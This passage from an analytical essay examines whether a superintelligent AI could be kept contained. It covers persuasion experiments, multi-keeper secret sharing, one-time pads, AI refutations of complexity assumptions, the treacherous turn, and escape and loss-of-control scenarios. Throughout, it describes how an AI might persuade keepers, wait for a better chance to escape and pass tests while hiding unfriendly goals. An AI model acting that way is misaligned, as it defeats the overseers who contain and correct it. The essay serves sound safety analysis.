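The debaters had even helped choose the topics, and the best performers could win £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

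The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied.

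When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on attitudes, or any effect on donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found covert persuasion far weaker than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it, with the first four weeks set aside for getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of those users had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

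The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a broader scale of three questions, the effect was small but detectable. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The difference was partly because four in ten users in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. But users who were likely to see more of the arguments weren't more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

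### From survey participants to keepers

These participants were giving opinions about public policy, where changing their minds had no consequences, or deciding what to do with £1, not guarding anything. If a keeper's willingness to release a system shifted as much as the average participant's view, from 5 to 18 on a 100-point scale, the keeper would still refuse. But averages can hide larger changes. Among participants who initially opposed a policy proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI.

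A keeper would also know that the system might be trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested the effect of a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that chatbots may have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. This warning roughly halved how much the chatbot changed their views. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. Careful training might protect keepers more than a few sentences did. But the warned participants' views still shifted, and the chatbots were far less capable than a superintelligence.

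Because volume matters, another possible precaution is to make the system write short replies and wait before sending them. In the experiments, this removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but it was still about as persuasive as they were. The results don't establish an upper limit on how persuasive 50 words could be if a superintelligence chose them for a particular reader.

Velez and colleagues' result suggests that the system would find it hard to be both subtle and effective, but it is less reassuring for keepers than for voters. Their chatbot had to wait for somebody to bring up the economy, whereas a keeper might talk to the system all day with its release constantly in mind, giving it more openings. The covert arguments in the study were also deliberately mild.

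The longer a keeper does the job, the more likely they also are to give in at some point. datawitch imagined having to play the game as an eight-hour shift every day. If a keeper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in on any one day, the chance of giving in at some point during a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31 percent. The daily risk might fall as the keeper gains experience, or rise as the system learns more about them.

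One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* observed that prison officers deal every day with prisoners who want to get out, yet few prisoners escape. The officers are not exceptionally strong-minded, but persuading one is rarely enough, because a single officer normally has no authority to free anyone and colleagues would notice an open door.

### Keepers who must agree

The AI-box rules give one person sole power to release the system, which excludes this kind of protection. Yudkowsky suggested versions in which the AI would have to persuade a majority or all of a committee of keepers, but he said he didn't have time to run anything that complicated. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the original games may have helped convince people in AI safety that containment was a dead end, and describes a report from RAND, an American think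 tank, as an attempt to revive the idea.

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, briefly discusses human keepers among other safeguards. It treats people as "side channels", ways to get around a security system without breaking it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that a superintelligence couldn't count on persuading people and would risk detection if it tried. They recommend making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by dividing a secret among them.

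The code that opens the box can be divided among the keepers so that release mathematically requires more than one of them to agree. Suppose the code is 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three keepers one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two keepers can draw the line and read off the code. One keeper alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve raises the number of keepers needed, and practical versions use a different arithmetic so that too few shares reveal nothing about the code. A keeper who has completely lost their judgement can then give away only one point, which is useless on its own.

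The risk of detection matters as much as the number of keepers. Suppose a system must persuade five keepers, one at a time, and has a 0.8 chance of persuading each. Any keeper it fails to persuade reports it. Its chance of persuading all five is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so if it tries, it will probably be reported and perhaps shut down. An unfriendly system that could tolerate its present situation might decide not to try. Carlsmith describes this kind of deterrence, which can work even if each keeper is fairly easy to persuade.

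Deterrence works less well if the system has little to lose. A system that expects its keepers to shut it down or change its goals next month may take a one-in-three chance of escaping, as some prisoners do even when the penalty for failure is death. Deterrence also requires the keepers to recognise an escape attempt. They might notice a threat or a bribe, but the superintelligence in the thought experiment only helps people, so they would have nothing to report.

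### When all the keepers see the same evidence

Requiring many people to agree protects against mistakes that they make separately. If each of three keepers has a 0.1 chance of giving in for reasons of their own, such as loneliness or greed, the chance that all three do is 0.001. But misleading evidence could convince all of them at once. If the chance of that is *q*, and each of *n* keepers otherwise gives in independently with chance *p*, the chance of a release is

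*q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*.

With *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.05, the chance of release is 14.5 percent with one keeper, 5.1 percent with three and 5 percent with ten. Adding more keepers cannot bring it below 5 percent. A committee may offer even less protection than this, because a superintelligence could try to raise *q*. It has little reason to persuade ten keepers one by one if it can produce one impressive record of good conduct that all ten will read.

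The petitioners show how *q* could become large. By the time the keepers vote, everybody knows about the cured patients and the proof, and several keepers may have relatives who took the pill. The keepers can discuss the case honestly and at length and agree unanimously, but still rely on evidence that an unfriendly system would also have produced. Sleeping on the decision doesn't change that evidence, and any intelligent friends they consult will have read the same news.

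Keepers can reduce *q* by relying on different evidence. One might study the system's internal workings without reading anything it writes, while another tests its designs without knowing how grateful its users are. A release would then require agreement between sources that the system can't easily falsify together. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can read a superintelligence's goals from its internal workings, and if keepers could do so reliably, they would already know whether it was friendly.

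A simpler policy is to refuse every request for release, however good the reasons. This guards against both manipulation and false evidence, and the keepers can ignore an argument without having to refute it. The drawback is that they must also keep a friendly system confined, and must refuse even when the warning about a worse rival is true. The policy also has to bind the people who appoint the keepers, since an owner who gives in to the petitioners can replace any keeper who still refuses.

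## Limits that hold for any intelligence

Intelligence does not help a system guess a random number, though a persuasive system may change its keeper's mind. Suppose a lock opens only with a code of 20 random bits and jams permanently after ten wrong guesses. There are 1,048,576 possible codes, so a system that knows nothing about the code has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock, however intelligent it is. If containment could depend entirely on limits like this one, greater intelligence would not help a system escape.

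### The RAND hypothesis

In their RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that people can make reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, because even the most capable system will be subject to limits of computation, information and physics. They want safeguards that force the system to use enough time, computing power and energy that people will probably notice an attack and can respond, but they don't expect a perfect defence.

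The framework comes from security engineering. A primitive is a building block that rests on mathematics or physics, and a protocol is a set of rules for how primitives work together. Practices keep the protocol usable by people, and a threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do. The threat model is especially useful in arguments about superintelligence because, without one, someone can answer every defence by giving the attacker another power.

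In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a secret message, and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to read it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater make stronger and stronger assumptions about AIvan, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer each time:

1. If AIvan can find a key stored on a networked computer, Alice and Bob keep the key offline.
2. If AIvan can pick up the faint signals that computers give off, they put their machines inside Faraday cages.
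3. If AIvan can break today's common ciphers, perhaps with a quantum computer, they switch to post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to resist such machines.
4. If AIvan has mathematics or physics that nobody else knows, they use a one-time pad made from truly random numbers.

Some layers of containment are more certain to hold than others. A Faraday cage works if engineers built it properly, and a post-quantum algorithm works if nobody finds a way to break it, whereas the one-time pad has a mathematical proof of security.

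### A cipher with a proof

A one-time pad is a string of random bits, at least as long as the message, that only Alice and Bob have. Alice flips each bit of her message where the pad has a 1, and Bob flips the same bits back. If the message is 10 and the pad is 01, Alice sends 11.

AIvan intercepts 11 and tries every possible pad:

| Pad | Message it would give |
|---|---|
| 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 10 |
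| 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 00 |

Every two-bit message is still possible, and exactly one pad leads to each. The four pads were equally likely, so the intercepted bits don't favour any message over another. In symbols,

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

for every message *m* and every intercepted text *c*. If AIvan already thought there was a 70 percent chance that the message was 10, it should still think so. A faster computer would only produce the table sooner. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this works for messages of any length, and that no cipher can do as well with a key shorter than the message. The method of dividing a release code among several keepers has a proof of the same kind.

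The proof has conditions, though. If Alice uses the same pad for two messages, AIvan can compare the two intercepted texts and learn every position where the messages differ. If she generates the pad with a computer program instead of a random physical process, AIvan may be able to work out what the program produced. The pad also doesn't stop tampering. AIvan could flip both bits on the way, turning Bob's 10 into 01, without knowing what either message means. Alice can guard against this by adding a short tag calculated with a second secret key. By making the tag long enough, she can make the chance of an undetected change as small as she likes, however intelligent AIvan is.

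Alice and Bob also have to exchange the pad before they need it, probably by hand. This is impractical for a bank with millions of customers, but it would be easy for a few keepers who work in the same building, so containment is one of the few practical uses for one-time pads.

### Searching for a short key

Nearly everyone else relies on ciphers that protect long messages with a short key, often 128 or 256 bits. In principle, AIvan can then try every key, and usually only one will produce a sensible message, but the number of keys makes this search difficult.

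| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 10^18 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^13 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3.7 × 10^51 years |

A machine that tried 10^18 keys per second would take nearly 800 times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. A superintelligence might build a much faster machine, so energy gives a better limit than speed. Under known physics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Suppose a machine used the Sun's entire output and had to erase only one bit for each key it tried. It could try every 128-bit key in a few billionths of a second, but trying every 256-bit key would take about 3 × 10^22 years, long after the Sun had burned out.

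Even this limit has exceptions. Physicists have described reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so aren't bound by that minimum. A large quantum computer could search *N* keys in about √*N* steps. Searching all 256-bit keys would still take it about 3.4 × 10^38 steps, as many as an ordinary computer would need to search all 128-bit keys.

These figures assume that AIvan can do no better than try the keys. A cipher might have a flaw that makes most of the search unnecessary, and nobody has proved that any short-key cipher is free of such flaws. A general proof would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People trust these ciphers mainly because experts have attacked them for years and failed, but in October 2026 AI systems gave them reason to trust that kind of evidence less.

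### The hardness assumptions that fell

Computer scientists often can't prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and work out what follows. AI systems refuted three of the best-known of these assumptions within a month.

Two of these hypotheses were about everyday calculations. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. The hypotheses were that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened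 it.

The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 would save less than 2 percent of the steps. Halving the work would require a list of more than 10^376 numbers. These figures ignore the constants in the new running times, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. However, they think the exponents can probably be reduced further.

The third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three variables, such as "*x* is true or *y* is true or *z* is false". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. The hypothesis is that for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles. If so, adding a fixed number of variables would always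 double the work.

As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows like

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

This grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so for any *c*, however small, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps. It also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

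In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every possibility only when the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every puzzle that anyone could enter.

### What this means for ciphers in use

None of these results breaks a cipher. An attacker who knows part of a message can turn the search for its key into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the conversion adds thousands of variables to represent the cipher's inner workings. A method slightly faster than exhaustive search on the whole puzzle may then be much slower than trying every key. Fortnow similarly notes that the new algorithm doesn't help with two other well-known problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also predicts, in Computational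 Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the algorithm will never beat the programs people already use for 3-SAT puzzles. He sees the world getting most of the benefits promised by a proof of P = NP without losing cryptography.

The results are more worrying for what they suggest about how far to trust this kind of evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a document, written about two years earlier, on why people believed the 3SUM hypothesis. The first reason given is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which by the document's own account is not mathematical evidence. People have a further reason to believe that P and NP differ, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. According to the document, no such theorem supported the 3SUM hypothesis, which was linked to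 only 15 or 20 equivalent problems.

A problem can also stay unsolved for a long time when people have tried almost the right thing. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried approaches like Claude's without success, using different algebraic identities. The approach that worked used an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

Researchers already knew faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths on certain idealised machines, which gave some warning that the hypotheses about those problems might fail. Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that nobody knew of such methods for general logic puzzles, and suggested that refuting the hypothesis about those might need other techniques. That hypothesis was refuted a few weeks later. So even leading experts can't reliably tell which assumptions are about to fail.

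AI has also found flaws in cryptography itself. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was under evaluation for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. This reduced the work of recovering a secret key in the smallest test version from 2^64 operations to about 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

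At the end of November, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken encryption, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The results were much less dramatic than the rumours. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. The attack would need a kind of computer that nobody has built yet and many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

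Some ciphers are more exposed than others. Public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange secrets without meeting, because each publishes one key and keeps a related one private. It is safe only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one, and Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that this rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. Because the keys are mathematically related, a mathematical discovery may reveal a shortcut for calculating the private one. Ciphers that use a single shared key have less structure of this kind to exploit, and keepers who can meet in person can agree on such a key without public-key encryption.

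The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is more encouraged by such attacks, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. HAWK fits her argument, since its designers withdrew it before anyone had to depend on it. But stress-testing only helps if whoever finds a flaw reports it. If keepers asked a contained superintelligence to test the cipher used to contain it, it could report nine flaws and hide a tenth. The keepers could easily check the nine but would have no way to confirm that there were no others.

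### How much a system can infer from little data

Ciphers hide particular facts, but the people containing an AI may also hope to keep it ignorant of the world in general. Yudkowsky argued against this hope in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and many scientists are as good as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one change per second, in a pattern that encodes a picture of about 4.2 million bits. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that.

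The scientists have decades to study a handful of pictures. They work out that the pictures show objects in a space with five dimensions, propose laws for how the objects move, and correct the laws when the third picture arrives. By the fifth picture they can predict almost everything they see. They turn out to be living in a simulation run by beings who are slower and less intelligent than they are, and they eventually use what they have learned to gain power in the outside world. The people of Earth are in the position of a contained AI. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame.

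In the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the physicist who blogs as titotal argues that it could not, because a few frames of an apple are compatible with far too many theories, and simpler theories than Einstein's explain them just as well.

A rough calculation supports him. When an apple falls one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories give predictions that differ by about a billionth of a metre. A pixel might cover a millimetre, which is a million times larger. The frames can't establish Newton's law that gravity weakens with distance either, because gravity's strength changes by only about 3 parts in 10 million over that metre. The frames fit a simpler rule than either theory, that things accelerate downwards at a constant rate.

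Yudkowsky's claim was more careful than titotal's title suggests. He said only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, and that it might still prefer Newton's theory. A mind could invent general relativity without evidence, as one elegant possibility among many, but it would have no good reason to act on it. This matters for escape because a plan that depends on one theory of the outside world fails if another theory is true. The system would need a plan that worked under most of the theories it considered plausible, or some way to get more data.

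The main constraint is the relevance of the data rather than the amount. Each bit can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 4.2 million bits could in principle pick out one theory from 2^4,200,000. But most bits in a picture of an apple would be the same whichever theory of gravity was true, so they can't help anyone choose between them.

Suppose one painkiller works for 60 percent of patients and another for 62 percent. Using only patients' reports, researchers would need to test each drug on about 9,300 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A superintelligence given the results for the first 50 patients couldn't do much better than guess which drug works better, because those results contain too little information. It might find other evidence, for example in the chemistry of the two drugs.

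This is a real limit on any intelligence, and it suggests that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to do experiments. But it is a weak barrier, because people would probably give the system most of the information it needed. Developers train today's AI models on huge amounts of human writing, which covers psychology, computer security and the habits of people who guard things. A superintelligence trained on the same writing would start with much more information than Yudkowsky's scientists had. It would also learn from its keepers' questions what they wanted and what they didn't know. Keepers could still withhold recent or local facts, such as the layout of the building, but the system might infer some of those too. Random secrets are the safest, because the system can't infer them from anything else it knows.

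### What the limits leave exposed

The Alice and Bob example makes cryptography look more useful for containment than it is. AIvan is an eavesdropper, so Alice and Bob succeed if it learns nothing. A contained superintelligence is more like Bob, because people want to talk to it and read its replies. Its advice could still be unsafe to follow even if a one-time pad kept the release code secret from it.

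A secret is only as safe as the systems and people that handle it. The message is ordinary text on somebody's screen before encryption and after decryption. A mistake in the encryption program may reveal the pad without contradicting Shannon's proof. A software fault could also let the system reset the counter on the lock that jams after ten wrong guesses. Keepers depend on suppliers for their chips, and most could not tell whether a supplier had altered the one that generates the random numbers.

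*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary by a writer called Otto on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly disputes the RAND report's claim that many existing safeguards might keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. Otto thinks this claim is clearly wrong, arguing that people have already defeated the safeguards the report finds promising. For example, the Stuxnet malware reached machines with no outside network connection. Otto also argues that someone who can manipulate people can get around a Faraday cage or a cipher, and that a system may need very little bandwidth to do harm.

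The attackers in these cases didn't break any law of physics or mathematics. The air gap stopped network signals, but people can carry software across a gap on a portable drive. A fundamental limit rules out one route, while a barrier has to block every route the attacker can find. A better air gap may be possible, for instance one that lets only paper in or out. But past failures shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that a barrier will hold against any intelligence. They have to show that an attacker could reach only the parts whose security has been proved, and no real building is made entirely of such parts.

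The report proposes requiring several people to act together as a defense against manipulation. Otto considers this the report's strongest part and quotes its conclusion that AIvan would have only "a vanishingly small chance of success" against such a chain of guards. He would be excited if that were true but isn't sure it is. The chance of success depends on how independent the guards are, and no theorem can guarantee their independence.

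New physics is a harder problem. If AIvan discovers an unknown kind of signal, the Faraday cage may fail, though the one-time pad will still hide any message AIvan intercepts. Otto compares the worst case to medieval knights trying to deny horses and swords to an enemy with nuclear weapons. The knights may succeed completely and still lose, because they have guarded only against the weapons they know about. He doesn't think this case is certain to arise, so he wouldn't dismiss the RAND approach.

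Otto's other main objection is about time and cooperation. The RAND report says people must keep re-evaluating their security. Otto thinks this could take years, which is too long if AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence quickly or even at a medium pace. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to protect infrastructure as well as secrets, which would mean securing weapons, power stations, water supplies and vehicles in many countries. This would need support from political leaders and probably the public, many of whom don't yet believe there is a danger.

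The move to post-quantum encryption suggests he is right about the pace. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the American standards agency published the first replacement ciphers in 2024 and that governments have set deadlines running to 2035. People had known about the threat for decades, and the replacement is mostly a change of software. In early December 2026, after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, the National Security Agency urged everyone to upgrade immediately. Government agencies also said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Upgrading can't protect messages that someone has already copied, since a later discovery may let them read those messages.

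A single laboratory could move much faster because it has only one building to protect and can give its own staff orders. It could hand out one-time pads, install locks that allow only a few guesses and replace its ciphers within weeks. These precautions would do nothing about a superintelligence built elsewhere by people who hadn't taken them.

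## How long containment must last and whether an escape can be undone

A laboratory that can't build a permanent barrier may still be able to build one that lasts long enough. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy take this middle position and see containment as a tool for testing. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major software isolation product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought engineers could probably fix the flaws that humans can easily find, but saw no reason to think any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. The value of a temporary barrier therefore depends on what people do while it holds and whether they could recover if it failed.

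### A small risk taken many times

Suppose a box has a chance *p* of failing each time somebody uses the system inside it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that the box survives *n* uses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Uses | Chance of survival if 1 use in 100 breaks the box | Chance of survival if 1 use in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
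| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |

A box with a 1 percent chance of failing on each question is fairly safe for ten questions but almost certain to fail within a thousand. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) concludes that people should use their most powerful systems as rarely as they can. Turchin supposes that an oracle might have to answer only 1,000 questions to solve humanity's hardest problems, such as ageing. If each answer carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, people would have a 90 percent chance of getting all of them safely. A self-driving car makes decisions every second, so it needs a far lower rate of fatal mistakes, which Turchin puts at less than one in 3 billion.

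Turchin compares containing an AI to running a nuclear power station. Engineers design a power station to keep the chain reaction steady, not to hold a nuclear explosion, and most of the safety systems stop the reaction from running away. The concrete building and the 30-kilometre evacuation zone are a weaker last resort. Turchin thinks a box could likewise hold a system of roughly human ability, as long as people prevented it from improving itself without limit. If it did improve itself that way, he thinks almost nothing could stop it. In his view, people could run an oracle of average human intelligence a billion times without any danger of it taking over the world, but a vastly superhuman one would be unsafe to run even once.

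If he is right, the favourable numbers in the table don't apply to a superintelligence, because the chance of failure on the first use is already too high. He offers no evidence for a particular threshold, though, and he admits that nobody knows where it lies. The comparison with a nuclear reactor also understates the difficulty of containment, because a superintelligence, unlike uranium, could study the controls meant to contain it.

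### An opponent that learns

Several barriers protect people best if they fail independently. Turchin calculates that if four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together only once in 10,000. But he acknowledges that the layers may face a single opponent, and that a system able to defeat one may also be able to defeat or bypass the rest.

Suppose the keepers don't know how capable their system is. They think there is a 0.9 chance that it is weak, in which case each layer has a 0.01 chance of failing, and a 0.1 chance that it is strong, in which case each layer has a 0.91 chance of failing. Overall, each layer still fails one time in ten. The chance that all four fail, however, is

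0.9 × 0.01⁴ + 0.1 × 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.069,

which is nearly 700 times higher than 1 in 10,000. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the system is strong, and a superintelligence would be strong by definition.

The risk may also grow with use, because the system can learn about the box and the people who run it. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 on the first use, 2 in 10,000 on the second, and so on. The box then has a 0.60 chance of surviving 100 uses and a 0.13 chance of surviving 200. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000, those chances would be 0.99 and 0.98.

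Assuming that the risk of escape is independent from one use to the next can also be too pessimistic. If a box either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, and the AI would exploit any flaw at once, then a hundred safe uses are a good reason to expect a hundred more. Engineers trust a bridge that has carried traffic for years for a similar reason. People containing an AI can't rely on this reasoning, because the AI may have already found a flaw and be waiting for a better moment to use it.

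### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Bostrom's treacherous turn is this kind of waiting. A system can have a good reason to wait whatever its goals. Suppose an unfriendly system would have a 0.2 chance of escaping today and a 0.9 chance in a year, when it will be more capable or its keepers less careful. If it would lose everything in a failed attempt, waiting is the better choice unless it thinks the chance that people will shut it down or change its goals first is more than about 0.78. While it waits, it has the same reason to behave well as the superintelligence that helped its visitors.

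Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, expect that a system that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if the test is for a property the system lacks. This makes a failed test much more informative than a passed one. Suppose a friendly system fails 1 test in 1,000 and an unfriendly one fails 50. A single failure multiplies the odds that the system is unfriendly by 50, while a single pass lowers them by only about 5 percent. A hundred passes would be strong evidence of friendliness if the tests were independent, but a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others.

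Testing is also risky. Babcock and colleagues warn that tests of whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". They imagine an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and scores higher by exploiting flaws in the game, which gives it a reason to look for flaws in the computer running the game. The first system with general human-level intelligence could come as a surprise, so its developers might think they were testing a game player and take no precautions.

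Some systems could pass every test in a box without hiding anything, because the box keeps them away from situations that would show how their goals differ from people's. Turchin gives the example of an AI that is told to remove all spherical objects from a room and cuts off the head of a person in it. In a room with no people, the same AI would have done nothing wrong.

Turchin also reports a more hopeful idea from Goertzel. A system can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so an observer should have a short period in which to read that decision. Turchin says this period might last only a millisecond. Observers would have to be watching at the right time and be able to read the system's thoughts, which he says is not possible with most neural networks. If the system had already become unfriendly and learned to conceal it during training, the period would be over before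 any test began.

### What people can do with the delay

Delay is still useful if people can use the time to learn the system's goals without relying on its behavior, perhaps by reading them from its internal workings. They might also find a way to build a friendly system to replace it. Containment then needs to last only until they succeed.

Suppose the box has a chance *f* of failing each year. If it holds, the researchers have a chance *s* of finding a reliable method that year. The chance that they find one before the box fails is

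(1 − *f*)*s* / [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)].

| Yearly chance that the box fails | Success in time if *s* is 0.02 | Success in time if *s* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Even if a box has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, fast researchers have a one-in-five chance of finishing their work before it fails. The delay would be worthless only if the box failed immediately or the research was hopeless. The main claim therefore holds only if one of these is true of every superintelligence that people might try to contain.

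A laboratory can also gain time for research by running the system rarely. The risk of an escape depends mainly on how much the system runs, and research can continue while it is switched off. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, ten uses a year give a yearly risk of only about 0.1 percent. A company that sold access to millions of customers would reach ten years' worth of those uses within seconds. Even a laboratory can't rely entirely on keeping the system off, because some research needs a running system, and a stored copy is safe only as long as nobody steals it or switches it back on.

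Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, thinks restricting AIs' options suits systems that are not yet superintelligent. He hopes people can restrict AIs that are too weak to overpower humanity but capable enough to do a great deal of safety research. He wants this reliance to be temporary, because he thinks people will probably need a mature science of AI motivations by the time they build a superintelligence. Turchin similarly thinks his own measures will work only if people use them to prevent a superintelligence from arising.

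This is a good case for containment, but someone who holds the main claim can accept it. If weaker systems do the research while contained, before a superintelligence exists, they help determine what kind of superintelligence people build. To refute the claim, a box would have to gain time by containing a superintelligence itself. The table shows that even a leaky box could do that, but not how leaky a real one would be.

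### Costly and impossible recoveries

The argument for the main claim also assumes that people can't undo an escape, but that depends on how far the escape has gone. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control can do great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be.

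*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a simpler division, taken from that year's International AI Safety Report, between cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases in which it is "impossible". Gruetzemacher notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since people might live on indefinitely but no longer decide anything important. This division fits the main claim better than a scale that ends in extinction, because people can lose control permanently and still survive.

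Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into accidents and attacks. In an accident, many AI systems might react to each other too quickly for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Separating the systems is often enough to end it, and stock exchanges already halt trading automatically for this reason. In an attack, an unfriendly system trying to stay free would adapt to whatever people did, so he recommends taking increasingly severe measures and keeping each one in place until people are sure the threat is over.

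An escaped AI would need computers, networks and electricity, and to survive without people it would eventually need factories and robots too. Cutting it off from these might halt the damage but leave dormant copies on unchecked machines, and those copies could start causing damage again once people restored the power and networks. People could prevent this by leaving the networks off for good or replacing the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do so unless the harm had already come close to threatening humanity's existence. Even a temporary power shutdown could affect billions of people through the loss of food, water and medical care.

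### Three emergency measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It found no measure likely to be both reliable and effective.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls would reduce its strength to about a tenth, so the data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer adds that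 the attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back.

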